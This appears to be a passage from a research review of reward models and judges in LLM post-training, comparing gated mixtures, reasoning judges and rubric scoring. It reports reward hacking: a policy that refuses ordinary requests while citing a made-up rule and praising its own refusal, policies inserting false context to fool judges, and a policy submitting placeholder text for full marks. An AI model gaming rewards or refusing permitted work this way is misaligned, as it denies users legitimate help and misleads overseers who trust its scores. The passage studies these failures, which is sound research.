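LatentRM's end-to-end training also added little beyond what ordinary written marks achieved. The model that wrote those marks was built to read several responses together, so the marks were already comparative. This may be why the generative reward transferred better here than in Wang and colleagues' experiment. As with LatentRM's accuracy, the gain over the scalar model could come as much from reading responses side by side as from reasoning. Each policy also came from a single training run.

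For learned experts, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* compares two versions of the same sparse mixture. One has the gate it learned from general preferences, and the other has a gate refitted to a chosen attribute. The researchers trained a policy on each version with GRPO and had a language model compare their answers to 200 prompts:

| Attribute | Adapted reward wins on the attribute | Unadapted reward wins on the attribute | Adapted reward wins on quality | Unadapted reward wins on quality |
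|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 53.0% | 45.5% | 52.5% | 45.5% |
| Scientific rigour | 52.0% | 44.5% | 52.5% | 45.0% |

A win rate of 53.0% to 45.5% is 106 wins to 91. A fair coin would produce a gap at least that large in either direction more than a quarter of the time, and the same is true of the gap for scientific rigour. The adapted policies also led by about as much on general quality as on the attribute, so the judge may have preferred their answers overall. Neither comparison includes a policy trained on a scalar head or a conventional mixture, so it remains unclear whether sparse experts are better for training.

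There is even less evidence for gates on named objectives. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) trained policies from the same starting model on ArmoRM, an ordinary scalar reward and the diffusion-based reward model it proposes. The policy trained on the diffusion-based reward did best on two chat benchmarks. The three reward models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what ArmoRM's gate contributes. Training one policy with the gate and another with fixed weights on the same objectives would isolate the gate's effect.

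### Do reasoning judges resist exploitation?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in a domain without checkable answers in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges on its marks. The non-reasoning judges learned only from these marks, while the main reasoning judges also learned to copy its reasoning traces. They then trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with each small judge as the reward, and the reference judge marked the policies' outputs.

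Almost every policy ended up with nearly full marks from the judge that trained it. The reference judge's marks depended on how that judge had learned:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's marks by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the reference judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasons, never saw the reference judge's traces | 86.0 | Low |
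| 4B, reasons, copied the reference judge's traces | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasons, copied the reference judge's traces | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement on fixed responses evidently doesn't predict whether training a policy on its reward will succeed. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while a judge with lower agreement and less than a third of the size succeeded. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the failure.

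The success was misleading, though. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from their best-scoring policy, and in every one it refused an ordinary request, cited a made-up rule forbidding it, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. This pattern fooled the reference judge even after they rewrote the instructions to warn against it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where the eight-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on creative writing and beat several much larger models. The reasoning judges had probably learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning.

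This exploit depends on an interaction, since a refusal is good when a rule forbids the request and bad when no rule does. The judges applied that dependence correctly but mistakenly relied on the response's statement of which rule applied. A policy trained on a pairwise judge similarly added requirements that its own answer satisfied, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. A policy can therefore exploit a context-dependent reward by putting false context in its response. A gate that reads only the prompt has an advantage here because the response cannot change its weights, but the objective scores it combines may still be easy to exploit.

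*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found the opposite ranking in creative writing. Its reasoning judges were more accurate than its answer-only judges at every size, but the answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. At their peaks, the policies differed by 126 Elo points on average, which on the usual scale means the stronger policy wins about two in three comparisons. Saturated probabilities can't explain this, because the study used online DPO, which needs only the judges' verdicts. In a separate comparison, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

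The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because in both, the winning judges resembled the reference judge. Liu and colleagues' reference judge reasons, and the judges that did well had copied its reasoning traces. In the creative-writing study, the reference judge and the winning judges all answer directly. When a different language model compared the best outputs from two of that study's eight settings, the policies trained with answer-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to even. Neither study used human raters, so they don't show which kind of judge trains policies that people prefer.

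A policy could also score well while writing repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the best answer-only policy's stories began with the same line, so its openings had almost stopped depending on the prompt.

### Exploiting criteria one at a time

Rubrics resemble named objectives weighted by prompt, since each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with a language model judging which criteria each answer met. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria the judge newly marked as met that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

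The most common error, about a third of the 53,447 cases, was giving credit for "A and B" when the answer contained only one of them. This is a simple case of a missed interaction. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the elements are present and 0 otherwise, the correct score is $ab$, so B earns a point only if A is also present. A judge that accepts either element gives $a + b - ab$, which changes the interaction coefficient from +1 to −1. Adding B to an answer that already has A then earns nothing, so the policy has no reason to supply both.

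A stronger judge didn't fully solve the problem. Strong models judging with the rubric preferred the trained policy, but those judging without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so extra material could earn credit but could not directly lose it. A claim's value in the score needed to depend on whether the claim was true and whether the reader needed it.

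Generative judges can also fail in ways that a scalar head can't. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a policy that was supposed to propose research ideas learned to submit placeholder text instead. The judge had the real paper's abstract for comparison, so it filled in the missing idea from that and gave the placeholder full marks. The average reward rose from near 0 to near 1.

### Does the policy learn the interaction?

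These studies measure average win rates, benchmark scores or agreement with a reference judge. None tests whether a single policy gives detailed answers to experts and brief ones to children, or matches its confidence to how likely it is to be right. The test of adapted sparse experts comes closest, but it trains a separate policy for each attribute, so neither the policy nor the refitted gate has to infer which attribute a user wants.

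A direct test would be to ask the trained policy the same questions on behalf of both kinds of reader, and compare the difference between its answers with the difference between the starting policy's. Suppose the starting policy writes 300 words for experts and 200 for children. If training changes these to 500 and 250, the gap has grown from 100 words to 250, so the policy adapts its length to the reader more than before. If training changes them to 500 and 400, the gap is still 100 words, so the policy has only become wordier. Training another policy on the same reward with the gate's weights shuffled between prompts, or with the judge's trace removed, would show whether the gate or the trace had produced the change.
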